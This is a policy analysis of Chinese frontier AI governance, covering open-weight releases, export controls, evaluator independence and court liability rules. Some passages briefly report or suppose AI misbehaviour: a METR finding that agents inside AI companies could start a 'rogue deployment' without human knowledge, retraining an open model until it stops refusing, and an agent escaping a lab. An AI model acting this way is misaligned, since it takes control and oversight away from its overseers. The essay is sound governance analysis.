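The group had to settle what "frontier AI" means, which had proved difficult in the scholars' draft laws. It defined the term by capability, with no threshold for model size or training compute, and included robots and groups of agents. This definition would cover a small, specialised model that is exceptionally good at designing viruses, which the size thresholds in the Scholars' Draft would miss. But a company could not tell from the definition in advance whether its model counts, so a law would also need a list of tests.

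The group sorted the effects of frontier AI into five areas:

- misuse and crime
- the reliability of information
- critical systems
- effects on thinking and social structures, such as employment and education
- catastrophic and existential risks

The report ranks the first three risks as the most pressing because they already cause considerable harm. It calls for "forward-looking assessment" of catastrophic risks because nobody understands well enough what could trigger them. This is more cautious than the conference's 2025 report, which Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also led. That report proposed international emergency procedures for suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models. The new report still recommends keeping the ability to take over a system, restore an earlier version or shut it down.

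The group also scored 24 countries on how well prepared they were for frontier risks, using 22 indicators in six dimensions and public information up to 31 August 2026. Most had reasonable institutions but were weaker at testing models, checking whether companies comply, and holding anyone accountable. Fewer than 30 percent of the countries had stable arrangements on some indicators, including the reporting of incidents and near misses and the capacity to limit what a deployed system is allowed to do.

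The study did not rank countries, which probably made it easier for experts from many of them to take part. Its reliance on public information is a bigger limitation, because a country could get no credit for a capable testing team that works in secret, or score well for a reporting system that nobody uses.

The report does not cover military AI. That is normal for a civilian project, but a state could use the same hacking model in civilian and military settings.

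### Fitting company policies into emergency planning

James Zhang and colleagues instead looked for a place in existing Chinese law where frontier safety might fit. Their team includes researchers from Tsinghua and Fudan universities, as well as Zhu Yue, the legal scholar at Tongji. They first posted their proposal in October 2025 and published a fuller version in June 2026.

Their starting point is the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, which put AI security on a list of areas to monitor, next to earthquakes and infectious diseases. The team would build its frontier safety policies into the first two of the Emergency Response Law's four phases:

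1. **Prevention and preparedness.** Each developer announces which dangerous abilities it will test for, what result will count as crossing a threshold, and what it will do then.
2. **Monitoring and early warning.** The developer repeats the tests at set intervals. A result over the threshold triggers the planned safeguards.

The two later phases, rescue and recovery, would work much as they do now. Monitoring in TC260's emergency guide for generative AI consists largely of watching the inputs and outputs of a running service. This can catch an attack in progress but cannot reveal a dangerous ability in a model that nobody outside the company has used yet.

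The proposal is practical in that it would extend a system officials already understand. It also defines a catastrophe as an event that causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, in line with China's top grade of natural disaster. Officials could plan for an event of that size without believing that AI might end humanity.

Its main weakness is that developers would write their own policies. A company could set its threshold so high that no model would reach it for years. The European Union's code for general-purpose AI partly addresses this problem. Under the code, companies should define at least one level of ability that no current model has reached and estimate when their own models will pass it. Chinese regulators could ask for the same estimate and check it against later tests. They would probably also have to set some minimum thresholds themselves.

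### Independence, money and access

Most organisations that test Chinese models have some reason to stay on good terms with the companies that build them. CAICT belongs to the ministry responsible for developing the industry, and it leads the alliance whose members' models it tests. It still reported that 11 of 15 coding models were at medium or high risk, so these ties do not stop it from publishing bad results. But it anonymises most of its results, so the worst performer avoids public embarrassment.

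Concordia AI, by contrast, is neither a ministry body nor a developer. But it wrote the companion to its manual with Z.AI, which employs three of the eight contributors. Tse and colleagues give the release of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. The example may be fair, and a developer knows better than most outsiders which safeguards are feasible, but someone without a stake in Z.AI should still check the example.

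Safety evaluators also face financial pressures. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes a market of vendors who promise to get companies through the government's filing process and larger firms that sell safety services. A vendor whose clients pay to pass has little incentive to look for problems the official test leaves out. State-backed laboratories do not depend on such clients, but they may hesitate to embarrass a company the government considers important. Weak independence is common outside China too. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found external reviews across the industry "far from independent".

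Access to unreleased models may matter even more. CAICT tested open models, and Concordia AI's first report covered models that companies had already released. The American evaluation group METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. This access led to a conclusion that nobody could have reached by testing a public chatbot. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge.

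Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. But the company chose the partners and set the conditions, and the 2023 Measures give outside evaluators no right to ask for similar access from other developers. If a Chinese developer built a model that crossed a red line and kept it for internal use, outside researchers could examine it only if the company invited them.

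## Should the most capable models be released openly?

Outside researchers need no invitation to test an open-weight model, because they can simply download it. So can anyone who wants to misuse it.

Open release is China's hardest frontier AI policy question because officials cannot undo it. They can suspend a chatbot or tighten a lenient standard, but if a published model turns out to be dangerous, copies will stay in circulation even if officials block later releases. Banning open release would also hurt the industry, since much of its success abroad comes from models that anyone can copy.

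### What China gains from open models

In 2025, Chinese open models overtook American ones in downloads for the first time, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosts more than 100,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore's national AI programme built one of its models on Qwen.

Companies have commercial reasons to release their models openly. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.AI, has said that the company kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but that the success of DeepSeek's R1 changed its leaders' minds. They saw that an open model could make the company famous and still bring in paying customers. Li also thinks openness is the only way into the American market, where people do not trust a Chinese company's online service. Customers who run the weights on their own computers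 don't have to send their data to China.

A shortage of chips strengthens the case for open release. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese start-ups struggle to serve their users while also training new models. Open release eases this strain because people who download a model run it on their own hardware.

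In *从代码开源到权重开放* (2026), Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei argue that open weights serve a wider strategy by spreading Chinese technology, protecting national sovereignty and helping Chinese chipmakers adapt their products. Zhang, a law professor in Chongqing, expects countries that adopt the models to "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them.

The sovereignty argument for open release is that a ministry or bank with its own copy of a model can run it offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut it off. This is a good reason to give Chinese institutions the weights but a much weaker reason to publish them, because a developer could supply those institutions under contract.

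Supporters also say that openness helps science and safety. *Open-Source AI* (2025), a Chinese research report, says it lets many more people use, debug and learn from models. Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post by a commentary account of the state broadcaster CCTV, makes a similar case for security. Training a top model can take tens of thousands of chips, but testing one takes far fewer, so many institutions can look for problems and check each other's findings. Small teams can also build safety tools cheaply. For instance, a power company could adapt an open model to search its own software for flaws without sending the code to anyone.

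A programmer can read ordinary source code and fix a faulty line, but nobody can find a dangerous ability by reading a model's weights, which are billions of numbers. Zhang and Xu make a related point when they argue that open weights depart from the traditional spirit of open source. Defenders still gain a great deal from open weights because they can run experiments that a company might not allow on its own servers, though attackers can run the same experiments.

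### What happens to the safeguards

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests and often add filters around it. Someone who has the weights can leave out the filters and retrain the model until it stops refusing, and the developer will not see this happen. When a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can watch for abuse, ban a user or fix a weakness for everyone at once.

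Version 3.0 of TC260's Safety Governance Framework describes how safety mechanisms can be unreliable in both closed and open models. The developer of a closed model designs the safeguards alone, using opaque rules that outsiders struggle to audit and users cannot adjust, and the model may misjudge which situations are harmful. The committee is also concerned that people can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that nobody can update or repair every copy.

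The passage is even-handed, but the weaknesses of open models are harder to fix than those of closed ones. A regulator could order the developer of a closed model to let auditors in, but neither of them can repair copies of an open model on computers they can't find. This doesn't settle the argument, because most open models are not dangerous enough for it to matter, but it does mean that open models have to be checked before release.

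Some Chinese scholars have proposed checks on open release. At a roundtable held by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels of control. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file with a regulator. Strategic and frontier technology would face a security assessment and real export controls. Core technology that affects national security would stay closed in principle, or open only within strict limits.

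Huang Li, another scholar, wants a negative list of models that nobody may publish. The two criteria are whether a model's weights could help someone work out how to make parts of a biological or chemical weapon, and whether people could use them to find flaws in computer systems. The weapons criterion is narrow enough to be workable, given good tests. The computer security criterion could cover almost every strong coding model, including those that defenders want most, unless Huang set a minimum skill level for it to apply.

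Both proposals are stricter about open models than the scholars' draft laws, two of which exempt them or relieve their developers of liability.

### Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai

Xi addressed the question when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. One of his four views on international AI development was that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". The next was about strengthening risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable. Towards the end of the speech, he called for better measures against loss of control.

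Webster, who edits the DigiChina translation project at Stanford, thinks some observers read too much into the line on open source when they took it as a final decision in favour of open weights. The phrase "open source and openness" comes from a 2017 government plan that predates large language models, where it referred to sharing technology in general. Xi has also paired development with security since at least 2014. Webster thinks the leadership wants both and has not decided how to balance them.

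That reading fits the speech better, because Xi did not explain what should happen when the two aims conflict. "Control" is also ambiguous here, since it can mean that people keep control of an AI system or that the state keeps control of a technology and who uses it. A published model may reliably follow its users' instructions and still be outside the state's control.

Diplomacy makes it harder for China to stop releasing its best models openly. At the same conference, 29 countries signed on as founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, and Cheung and Wang think access to models is the main thing it offers them. Those governments would notice if Beijing closed its best models a year later.

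### Kimi K3

The day before Xi spoke, the Beijing start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3. *AI's open weights and closed doors* (2026), a briefing by the risk consultancy AKE Group, reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and that Moonshot called it the largest open-weight system yet built. Within a day the model had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known coding leaderboard, The Wire China reported. Moonshot uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day early.

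Officials therefore had eleven days to see how good the model was and stop the upload. Reuters had reported on 7 July that the commerce ministry was already talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting the most advanced models. Webster infers that Beijing did not consider K3 an unacceptable risk. The inference is reasonable, but officials may have lacked a procedure for judging the model that quickly, and their silence would then be weaker evidence of how they viewed the risk.

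Outside tests found Chinese models well behind the best American ones at hacking, though K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

One defence of the release is that hardly anyone can run K3. A senior engineer at Z.AI told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to use such models at a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, the one country that has it, already has better models. K3 is far too large for an ordinary computer's memory, since its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each.

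This protection will weaken with time. Hardware gets cheaper while the published weights stay available, and a criminal group can rent computers or steal access to them. Someone may also use a large model to train a smaller one that retains much of its capability.

### GLM-5.3's release in stages

Z.AI was more cautious with GLM-5.3, letting vetted security partners test the model before publishing the weights. The weights were public by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

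If a model is good at finding software flaws, a staged release lets security teams use it to find and repair some of them before attackers get the same tool. It also gives the company a last chance to cancel the final stage. This is a real safeguard only if some test result would be bad enough to make the company cancel, and ideally the company would name that result in advance.

How much a head start helps depends on the danger. A few weeks may be enough to update a web browser, but not factory equipment that engineers can update only during an annual shutdown. A head start helps very little against biological weapons, because human vulnerability to a new disease cannot be fixed quickly.

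No Chinese rule required Z.AI to release the model in stages, and the 2023 Measures on generative AI do not regulate publishing weights as such. Before October 2026, a developer could make this decision largely on its own.

### The export notice of October 2026

On 16 October the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry issued Announcement No. 48 (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026), which combines a proposal with a requirement that took effect the same day.

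The proposal would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI and are grouped into large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The public could comment on these draft additions until 15 November.

Until the revised catalogue takes effect, a company must register on a MOFCOM website before it exports any of the listed technologies. This requirement is already in force and also covers exports that have begun but not finished. Registration is required when a company transfers ownership abroad, licenses Chinese technology for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and MOFCOM can add other cases. On the form, the company must state who is exporting, who will receive the technology and where, what it is for,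 and roughly what it will earn.

MOFCOM's spokesperson explained the plan in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), which CCTV News published the same day. Publishing weights counts as an export, but open release of restricted AI technology would get an automatic licence, which in practice lets a company export as soon as it files a report. The controls would not cover technology already made public through open release or academic papers, so they should not affect K3's existing weights.

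The treatment of a restricted model would depend on how it leaves China:

| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
| --- | --- |
| The company publishes the weights | Export, with an automatic licence |
| The company runs it on its own cloud abroad | Export, and an automatic licence may apply |
| The company installs it on a foreign customer's computers | Export, normally needing an ordinary licence |
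| Foreign users reach it through an app, website or programming interface | Not an export of the model |
| The company puts a light version on users' devices | Not an export of the model |

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reported the exemption for programming interfaces, which makes sense because the weights stay with the company. It is stranger that a developer would need an ordinary licence to install a closed model for one foreign bank, but would get permission automatically to give the same model to the whole world. This is understandable if the aim is to protect commercially valuable technology while encouraging open source. But if the aim is to prevent misuse, open release should face the stricter rule, because the bank is a known customer bound by a contract. A company could also avoid the ordinary licence by publishing its weights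 first.

The draft would ban the export of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, with no possibility of a licence, and would restrict AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. The ban's effect on open release depends on whether it covers general-purpose models that can write such code once someone removes their safeguards. If it does, it could stop companies from publishing most of the best coding models. If it covers only specialised tools, it would hardly affect those models.

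Early practice suggests that MOFCOM does not intend a broad ban. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and had completed both open releases and overseas licensing. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) presented this to English readers as clearance. Strictly speaking, the companies had registered rather than been cleared, because the licensing system was still a draft and the notice sets no standard that a company must meet to register.

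Registration gives officials warning before an open release, which the 2023 Measures do not. But the form covers recipients and revenue, which suits a sale better than a free download, because nobody can list everyone who downloads a model. The form also doesn't require the company to say whether it has tested the model for dangerous abilities. Two lawyers who took part in discussions of the draft told Yuyuan Tantian that companies now mainly want to know whether clearer operating instructions will follow.

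### Three tests for a restricted model

Yuyuan Tantian gave three measures that the draft uses to identify what needs control:

- training computation above 10²⁶ operations
- more than 2 trillion parameters
- abilities at the level of the world's top ten

Training data could also put a model of any size on the list. A model trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" could not be exported, and one trained on "important data" would be restricted.

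A common rule for estimating training computation is:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the small pieces of text from which a model learns. Many large models use only a few of their many parts for any one token, so their active parameters are a small fraction of the total. The 6 comes from about two operations per active parameter when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust the model.

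Take an imaginary model with 2.2 trillion parameters in total, of which 50 billion are active, trained on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

The model's computation is only 9 percent of the 10²⁶ threshold. With the same data, it would need about 556 billion active parameters to reach that threshold. It meets the parameter threshold if officials count total parameters, but falls far short if they count only active ones.

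Conversely, a model with 600 billion parameters, all of them active, would use 1.08 × 10²⁶ operations on the same data, so it would meet the computation test but not the parameter test. Whether it would be restricted depends on whether meeting one test is enough or a model must meet all three. Yuyuan Tantian listed the tests as examples and did not explain how they combine.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which puts it over the threshold. AKE reported that independent evaluators ranked it third among model families on several combined benchmarks, so it would probably also meet the ability test. A similar model published under the new catalogue could therefore be restricted but would still get an automatic licence for open release.

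The ability test comes closest to what safety researchers worry about, but a ranking is a poor measure of danger. If a model that can help a novice make a pathogen drops from ninth in the world to eleventh because two better models appear, it is no less dangerous. A small model built only for biology might never appear in a general ranking. A relative test is logical for an export authority that wants to protect China's lead, because old technology stops being valuable. MOFCOM has said it will remove outdated technologies from the catalogue. A safety regulator would need a fixed threshold of ability, like the red and yellow lines that Shanghai AI Lab uses.

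### Is a crackdown coming?

Observers have predicted since early 2025 that Beijing would force Chinese companies to close their models, but the companies have kept releasing them openly. Webster argued in August 2026 that people should stop expecting this to happen. He thinks officials will step in only when they see a security risk that outweighs the benefits of open release and that they cannot reduce in other ways.

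He doubts that political dissent will be the reason China restricts open release. People in China have to identify themselves to get online and reach large audiences, so the state could probably trace anyone who used a model to organise opposition. A cyber threat is a more plausible reason, but China's systems were already vulnerable to skilled foreign governments. A new model would help only attackers who have the motive, expertise and computers but lack a good enough model, and it is hard to know how many there are. A demonstration that a model could help create a biological weapon might alarm leaders more. Even then, they could require companies to remove dangerous material from training data instead of banning open release.

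Finally, he argues that Chinese officials could learn of new dangers in time to stop a release that was still in preparation. The consensus in Silicon Valley is that the best open Chinese models are about six months behind the best American ones, so the Americans should encounter those dangers first.

That is a real advantage, but it depends on Americans recognising the danger and disclosing it promptly. If they took eight months to discover what a model could do, a Chinese equivalent might already be public by then. Chinese developers are also trying to catch up, and the plan becomes less safe as the gap narrows.

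Cheung and Wang, writing four days before Webster, thought Beijing was moving towards tiered control, with basic models released freely, frontier models reviewed and the most sensitive ones kept in China. Their evidence included Chen Bing's proposal, MOFCOM's meetings with the companies, and a July post in which Yuyuan Tantian explained the same logic to ordinary readers. The Trivium China Podcast similarly said Beijing was moving to limit the spread of its open models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* noted that nothing had been decided, but advised businesses to keep a backup and not to assume that every future Chinese model would have downloadable weights.

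The October draft partly matches each forecast. It sorts technology into free, restricted and banned categories, much as Cheung and Wang expected. But MOFCOM proposes to let companies publish restricted models almost automatically, which is closer to what Webster expected. Chen, by contrast, wanted frontier models to undergo a security assessment.

Companies may also close their models without state pressure. Alibaba sold the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its online service, which Webster suggests was probably meant to bring customers to its cloud business. It went back to publishing weights for its top models with Qwen 3.8. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* says it is uncertain whether companies can make money from open models in the long term, and warns that government support may not last.

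Catherine Thorbecke takes a middle position in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026). She thinks Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, but is not doing so. China's Foreign Trade Law already lets the ministries revise the catalogue, so once the new entries are in force, MOFCOM could require an ordinary licence for open release without a new law.

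## Who should pay when an AI system causes harm?

Export rules and filings apply to an AI model before or around its release, while courts usually deal with it only after someone has been hurt. Chinese judges have had to decide such cases without an AI law. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court, the country's highest court, issued a 24-article opinion on how to handle them. The opinion, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*, covers disputes ranging from cloned voices to car crashes.

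Sarah Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the opinion is a judicial policy document, not legislation or a formal judicial interpretation. It creates no new law but guides judges in applying existing statutes, mainly the Civil Code, and carries considerable authority in practice.

The court set up a drafting group in 2025 and consulted lower courts, companies, scholars and government departments, according to Jiang Peishan's *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026), an account in the court's newspaper. Shen Weixing, who heads an institute on AI and law at Tsinghua University, said in a CCTV interview (2026) that the biggest worry during drafting was that new rules would hold back the technology. The drafters left out questions they saw no consensus on, including whether developers may train models on copyrighted works.

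### Fault liability and strict liability

Under fault liability, a company pays for harm only if it was careless or meant to cause it, and the victim normally has to prove this. Under strict liability, also called no-fault liability, the company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Chinese law also has a rule in between, presumed fault, under which the company pays unless it can show it was careful.

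Article 3 of the opinion makes fault liability the default for AI. Judges may use the other two rules only where a statute clearly provides for them. According to *People's Daily* (2026), the reason is that heavy liability at an early stage could discourage companies from innovating.

Suppose an accounting firm gives an AI agent broad permissions to tidy its files, and the agent deletes records that cost 2 million yuan to reconstruct. The provider had followed accepted safety practice by testing the agent, warning customers to limit permissions and fixing the faults it knew about.

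| Rule | What someone has to prove | Who bears the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fault | The firm must prove that the provider was careless | The firm, because the provider was careful |
| Presumed fault | The provider must prove that it was careful | The firm, if the provider kept good records |
| Strict liability | The firm must prove that the agent caused the loss | The provider, perhaps with a reduction because the firm gave the agent too much access |

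The first row would probably apply under the court's opinion, so the accounting firm would pay for its own loss unless the provider had promised something better in their contract.

Strict liability would spread the cost across customers. If the agent has 100,000 customers and one of them suffers such a loss each year, the provider could cover it by adding 20 yuan to everyone's annual fee. Strict liability would also give the provider more reason to spend on safety. If a backup system cost 500,000 yuan a year and prevented half of these losses, a provider that pays for every loss would buy it, because it would save an average of a million yuan a year in payouts. But if no company in the industry used the system yet, a provider that is safe from lawsuits as long as it follows common practice would have no legal reason to buy it.

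A court could close that gap by deciding that the whole industry is careless. Article 3 gives judges some room to do this because it requires them to consider both the precautions a company took and those that were technically possible.

### What counts as careless?

Article 3 lists what judges should weigh: how people use the system, how autonomous and transparent it is, how much harm it could do and how widely, what developers and providers did to prevent harm, and how well the user could foresee and control the damage.

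Autonomy matters most for agents, and the article does not specify whether greater autonomy raises or lowers liability. The natural reading is that it raises the developer's and provider's duty of care, because the user is no longer watching each step and only the people who built the system can make it safe. But a developer could argue that it could not have foreseen what a very autonomous agent would do, and so was not at fault. If judges accepted this argument, developers would have the least liability for the systems that are hardest to predict.

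Sun Haoliang, a vice president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, writes in *规则转译* (2026) that a high-risk use such as medicine or finance raises the provider's duty of care but does not make the provider strictly liable. Fang Jianzhong, a professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, supports the opinion in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* (2026) but thinks the rules need more work, because he finds it hard to tell what standard judges should use for fault or where the exemptions for open and closed models end.

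Judges will probably borrow a standard of care, and TC260's frameworks are an obvious source. The default rule would then be only as strict as the safety practice it refers to. If the industry has no accepted test for dangerous hacking abilities, a court could hardly find a company careless for not running one.

Users have duties as well. Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong (2025) argue in *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源* that most users should check results and label AI content, while professional users whose work could create serious risks should also manage those risks and maintain their systems. On that view, an accounting firm that gave an AI agent access to its only copy of the records would have a weak case against anyone else if the agent damaged them.

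Proving fault is difficult when the other side has all the logs. Sun explains that under the opinion, a court can collect or preserve evidence itself and, if a company refuses without good reason to hand over electronic data, can presume that the other party's claim is true. These powers may help victims more than a change in the liability rule would, because a provider that kept no usable records of what its agent did, or won't show them, could lose even under fault liability.

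### The notice rule for chatbots

The court adapted a rule written for websites to cover generative AI services. Under Article 7, if a chatbot produces content that damages someone's reputation or privacy, the victim can notify the provider with initial evidence and proof of identity. The provider is liable if it then fails to take prompt measures, such as stopping the model from generating the content. A user who deliberately provokes the harmful output is liable too.

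This is a "safe harbour", a set of conditions under which a company is not liable. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, defended it in a CCTV report (2026), arguing that providers cannot know in advance what users will type and that models produce too much text for anyone to screen it all for infringement. Once a victim has complained, the provider knows what to look for.

A provider that waits for complaints could still be liable. Jiang reports that members of the court's adjudication committee, which reviewed the draft, said judges might apply Article 1197 of the Civil Code. That article makes an internet company jointly liable if it knew or should have known that a user was harming someone through its service and did nothing. The opinion has no separate article on this, but the drafters addressed it in a published commentary.

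Courts had reached different results before the opinion. In June 2025 a user named Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave wrong information about a campus. When Liang objected, the chatbot repeated that the campus existed and offered 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After Liang showed it the university's website, it corrected itself and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan. According to 浙江法治报 (2026), the court held that an AI is not a legal person, so its promise was not binding and did not count as a promise by the company. The provider owed Liang nothing. In another case, over a chatbot that invented a criminal charge, the provider lost.

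The notice rule suits false statements, which a provider can often stop before they do much more damage. It is nearly useless for the deleted records, since nobody can send a notice about a deletion before it happens. Article 7 also covers only content that infringes personal rights such as reputation and privacy, so harm from an agent's actions would normally fall under the general fault rule.

### Cars and other machines

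Judges treat AI differently when it has a physical form. Sun explains that physical AI products, such as self-driving cars, come under product liability because they can directly injure people and damage property. The same presumably applies to household robots.

Product liability is strict, so the victim has to show that the product was defective but not that the manufacturer was careless. Judges decide whether a product is defective by considering what it is for, how far it learns by itself and how much control the user has. Chinese product law has traditionally excused a manufacturer if the science of the day could not have revealed the defect. That defence could matter a great deal for AI systems whose abilities surprise their developers.

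When a defect and the driver's carelessness together cause a crash in a car with driver assistance, the victim can claim against both the driver and the manufacturer or seller. Shen calls this sharing between human and machine. Each party pays according to its responsibility, or equally if nobody can work out the shares. China Daily's English-language article *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use* (2026) makes the rule sound broader. It says the driver, manufacturer and seller "will share the liability" for any accident involving such a car, but a careless driver in a car with no defect would still pay alone.

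Liu Xi (2026) reports in *“临危甩锅”成历史* that courts can also order manufacturers to supply complete records of what the driving system did. This should make it harder for a carmaker to escape blame by arguing that its system switched off a second before the collision.

The distinction between machines and software makes sense for ordinary products, because a car can kill people and a chatbot usually only misinforms them, but it works less well for agents. A program that controls a power company's servers is software, yet it could hurt more people than a car could. If a court classed the program as a generative AI service, its victims would have to prove fault, while someone hit by a defective delivery robot would not.

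### Should the riskiest systems face strict liability?

The best argument for strict liability is that the developer of a dangerous system knows most about it, profits from it and decides whether to release it. The victims may have had no dealings with the developer. Chinese law already makes the operators of nuclear plants pay without proof of fault, for much the same reasons.

Liu Ruishuang partly supports this position in a study of medical AI, *人工智能对医疗损害责任归责原则影响的探讨* (2025). Liu accepts the traditional liability rules while a doctor remains in charge, but thinks they no longer fit once a highly autonomous system changes who or what caused the injury. Applying them then would, in Liu's view, upset the balance between doctors and patients. Liu wants legislators to give AI operators compliance duties and to define a standard of "reasonable AI", comparable to the "reasonable person" standard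 judges use to assess human conduct.

Most of the other scholars prefer fault-based liability. *生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权责任的体系解构与制度重构*, a study of generative AI providers, rejects strict liability as inconsistent with legal principle. It proposes instead that providers have duties to respond to complaints and to take steps to prevent harm. Shen defends fault-based liability on more practical grounds, arguing that a company that has done nothing wrong should not have to fear being sued constantly.

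The main difficulty with strict liability is deciding which systems it should cover. General-purpose models have thousands of uses, and a developer that had to pay for every loss might withdraw useful products or leave the market to the largest firms. A narrow rule for models with specified dangerous abilities would avoid most of these problems, but legislators would first need tests and thresholds, which the scholars' draft laws lack.

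### Safe harbours for careful or open developers

Another kind of safe harbour, which also appears in the second version of the Model Law, would protect companies that follow approved safety practices. It gives companies a reason to comply and makes clear what they must do. The obvious objection is that safety would stay at the approved level, and China's current assessment mostly covers content. The protection would have to expire whenever the standards changed and exclude risks the company knew about.

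The court has gone further for open-source software. Judges should consider the licence, the developer's safety measures and what it disclosed, and may excuse the developer from liability accordingly. According to *以人为本智能向善* (2026), the court newspaper's overview, someone who provides free, open-source code modules and has publicly explained their functions and safety risks may owe nothing. Shen's reasons are that open release helps others build on the work, and that the publisher is not paid and cannot control what happens to it afterwards.

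It is unclear how much this helps the developer of an open-weight model. The rule appears in the part of the opinion on intellectual property, so judges might not extend it to a cyberattack or an injury. They might also doubt that billions of trained parameters are a "code module". If judges did extend the rule, disclosure would be a poor condition for excusing the developer of a dangerous model, because a warning on the download page helps people who install the software but does not protect a hospital that someone attacks with it.

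### Insurance and compensation funds

Insurance allows a victim to be compensated before anyone settles who was careless. China already does this for road accidents. Drivers must buy basic cover, and a public fund can pay emergency medical costs when the driver has fled or is uninsured. A similar scheme for AI agents could pay the accounting firm quickly and let the insurer argue with the provider afterwards. Insurers could also charge less to companies with better safeguards.

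Insurers would need to know which safeguards work. Car insurers have records of millions of crashes, but no comparable records exist for autonomous agents, let alone for catastrophic misuse of a frontier model. An insurer that cannot estimate a risk will charge too much, exclude it from the policy or set a low limit on what it pays. A public fund can accept risks that insurers refuse, but taxpayers will subsidise the riskiest models unless developers pay into the fund in proportion to the danger they create.

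### What lawsuits cannot do about frontier risks

Unlike the 2023 Measures, the Civil Code also covers harm from unreleased models. If an unreleased agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and damaged another firm's systems, the other firm could sue.

But a company cannot pay more than it has, and money cannot remedy mass deaths. If an attack carried out with a developer's model did 500 billion yuan of damage and the developer was worth 20 billion, even strict liability would recover only 4 percent. The developer's managers would know in advance that the company could not pay the rest, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest possible harms.

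Victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack might not know whom to sue, because an attacker could combine and retrain several open models and leave no sign of which one found the flaw. Even if the model were identified, a court would have to decide whether its developer should be liable for a criminal's use of it. Xu Wei (2025) argues in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* that when generated content infringes personal rights, providers should not have to compensate for downstream harm, and that damages should be modest because few people normally see a chatbot's answer. That is reasonable for a false statement in a private conversation, but if the same exclusion applied to a model that helps with hacking, the provider would owe nothing for nearly all of the loss.

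Finally, most lawsuits begin after the harm, though the court lets people seek an injunction, an order to stop, when AI content is violating their personal rights or is about to. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) gives the example of someone whose altered face appears in false sexual claims. The Civil Code also lets people whose safety is threatened demand that whoever is responsible remove the danger. Both routes require the victim to foresee the threat and prove it. People who have never heard of an unreleased model can't do either, and the employees who have read its test results are not the ones entitled to sue.

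## How does rivalry with the United States affect the debate?

Chinese and American courts each have little power over AI models built in the other country, so Chinese experts who worry about frontier AI have a reason to want talks with Washington. But the US government asks for caution while limiting the chips that Chinese developers can buy and openly trying to stay ahead of China.

Chinese experts on both sides of the debate can cite relations with the United States to support their position. Those who want Chinese companies to test for dangerous abilities can point out that the two presidents have put AI risk on their agenda, while those who think strict rules would only help the Americans can cite the chip restrictions that Washington tightened three days before the presidents met in November.

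### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Chinese and American officials had held one round of AI talks before, in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Six months later President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks then stopped for two years.

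Anthropic's Mythos model helped restart AI talks between the two governments. Julian Gewirtz, a former senior China director at the US National Security Council, says in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that senior Trump officials mocked AI safety until they learned what Mythos could do. When Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, the two presidents agreed to open a government-to-government dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the American side on AI, wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals.

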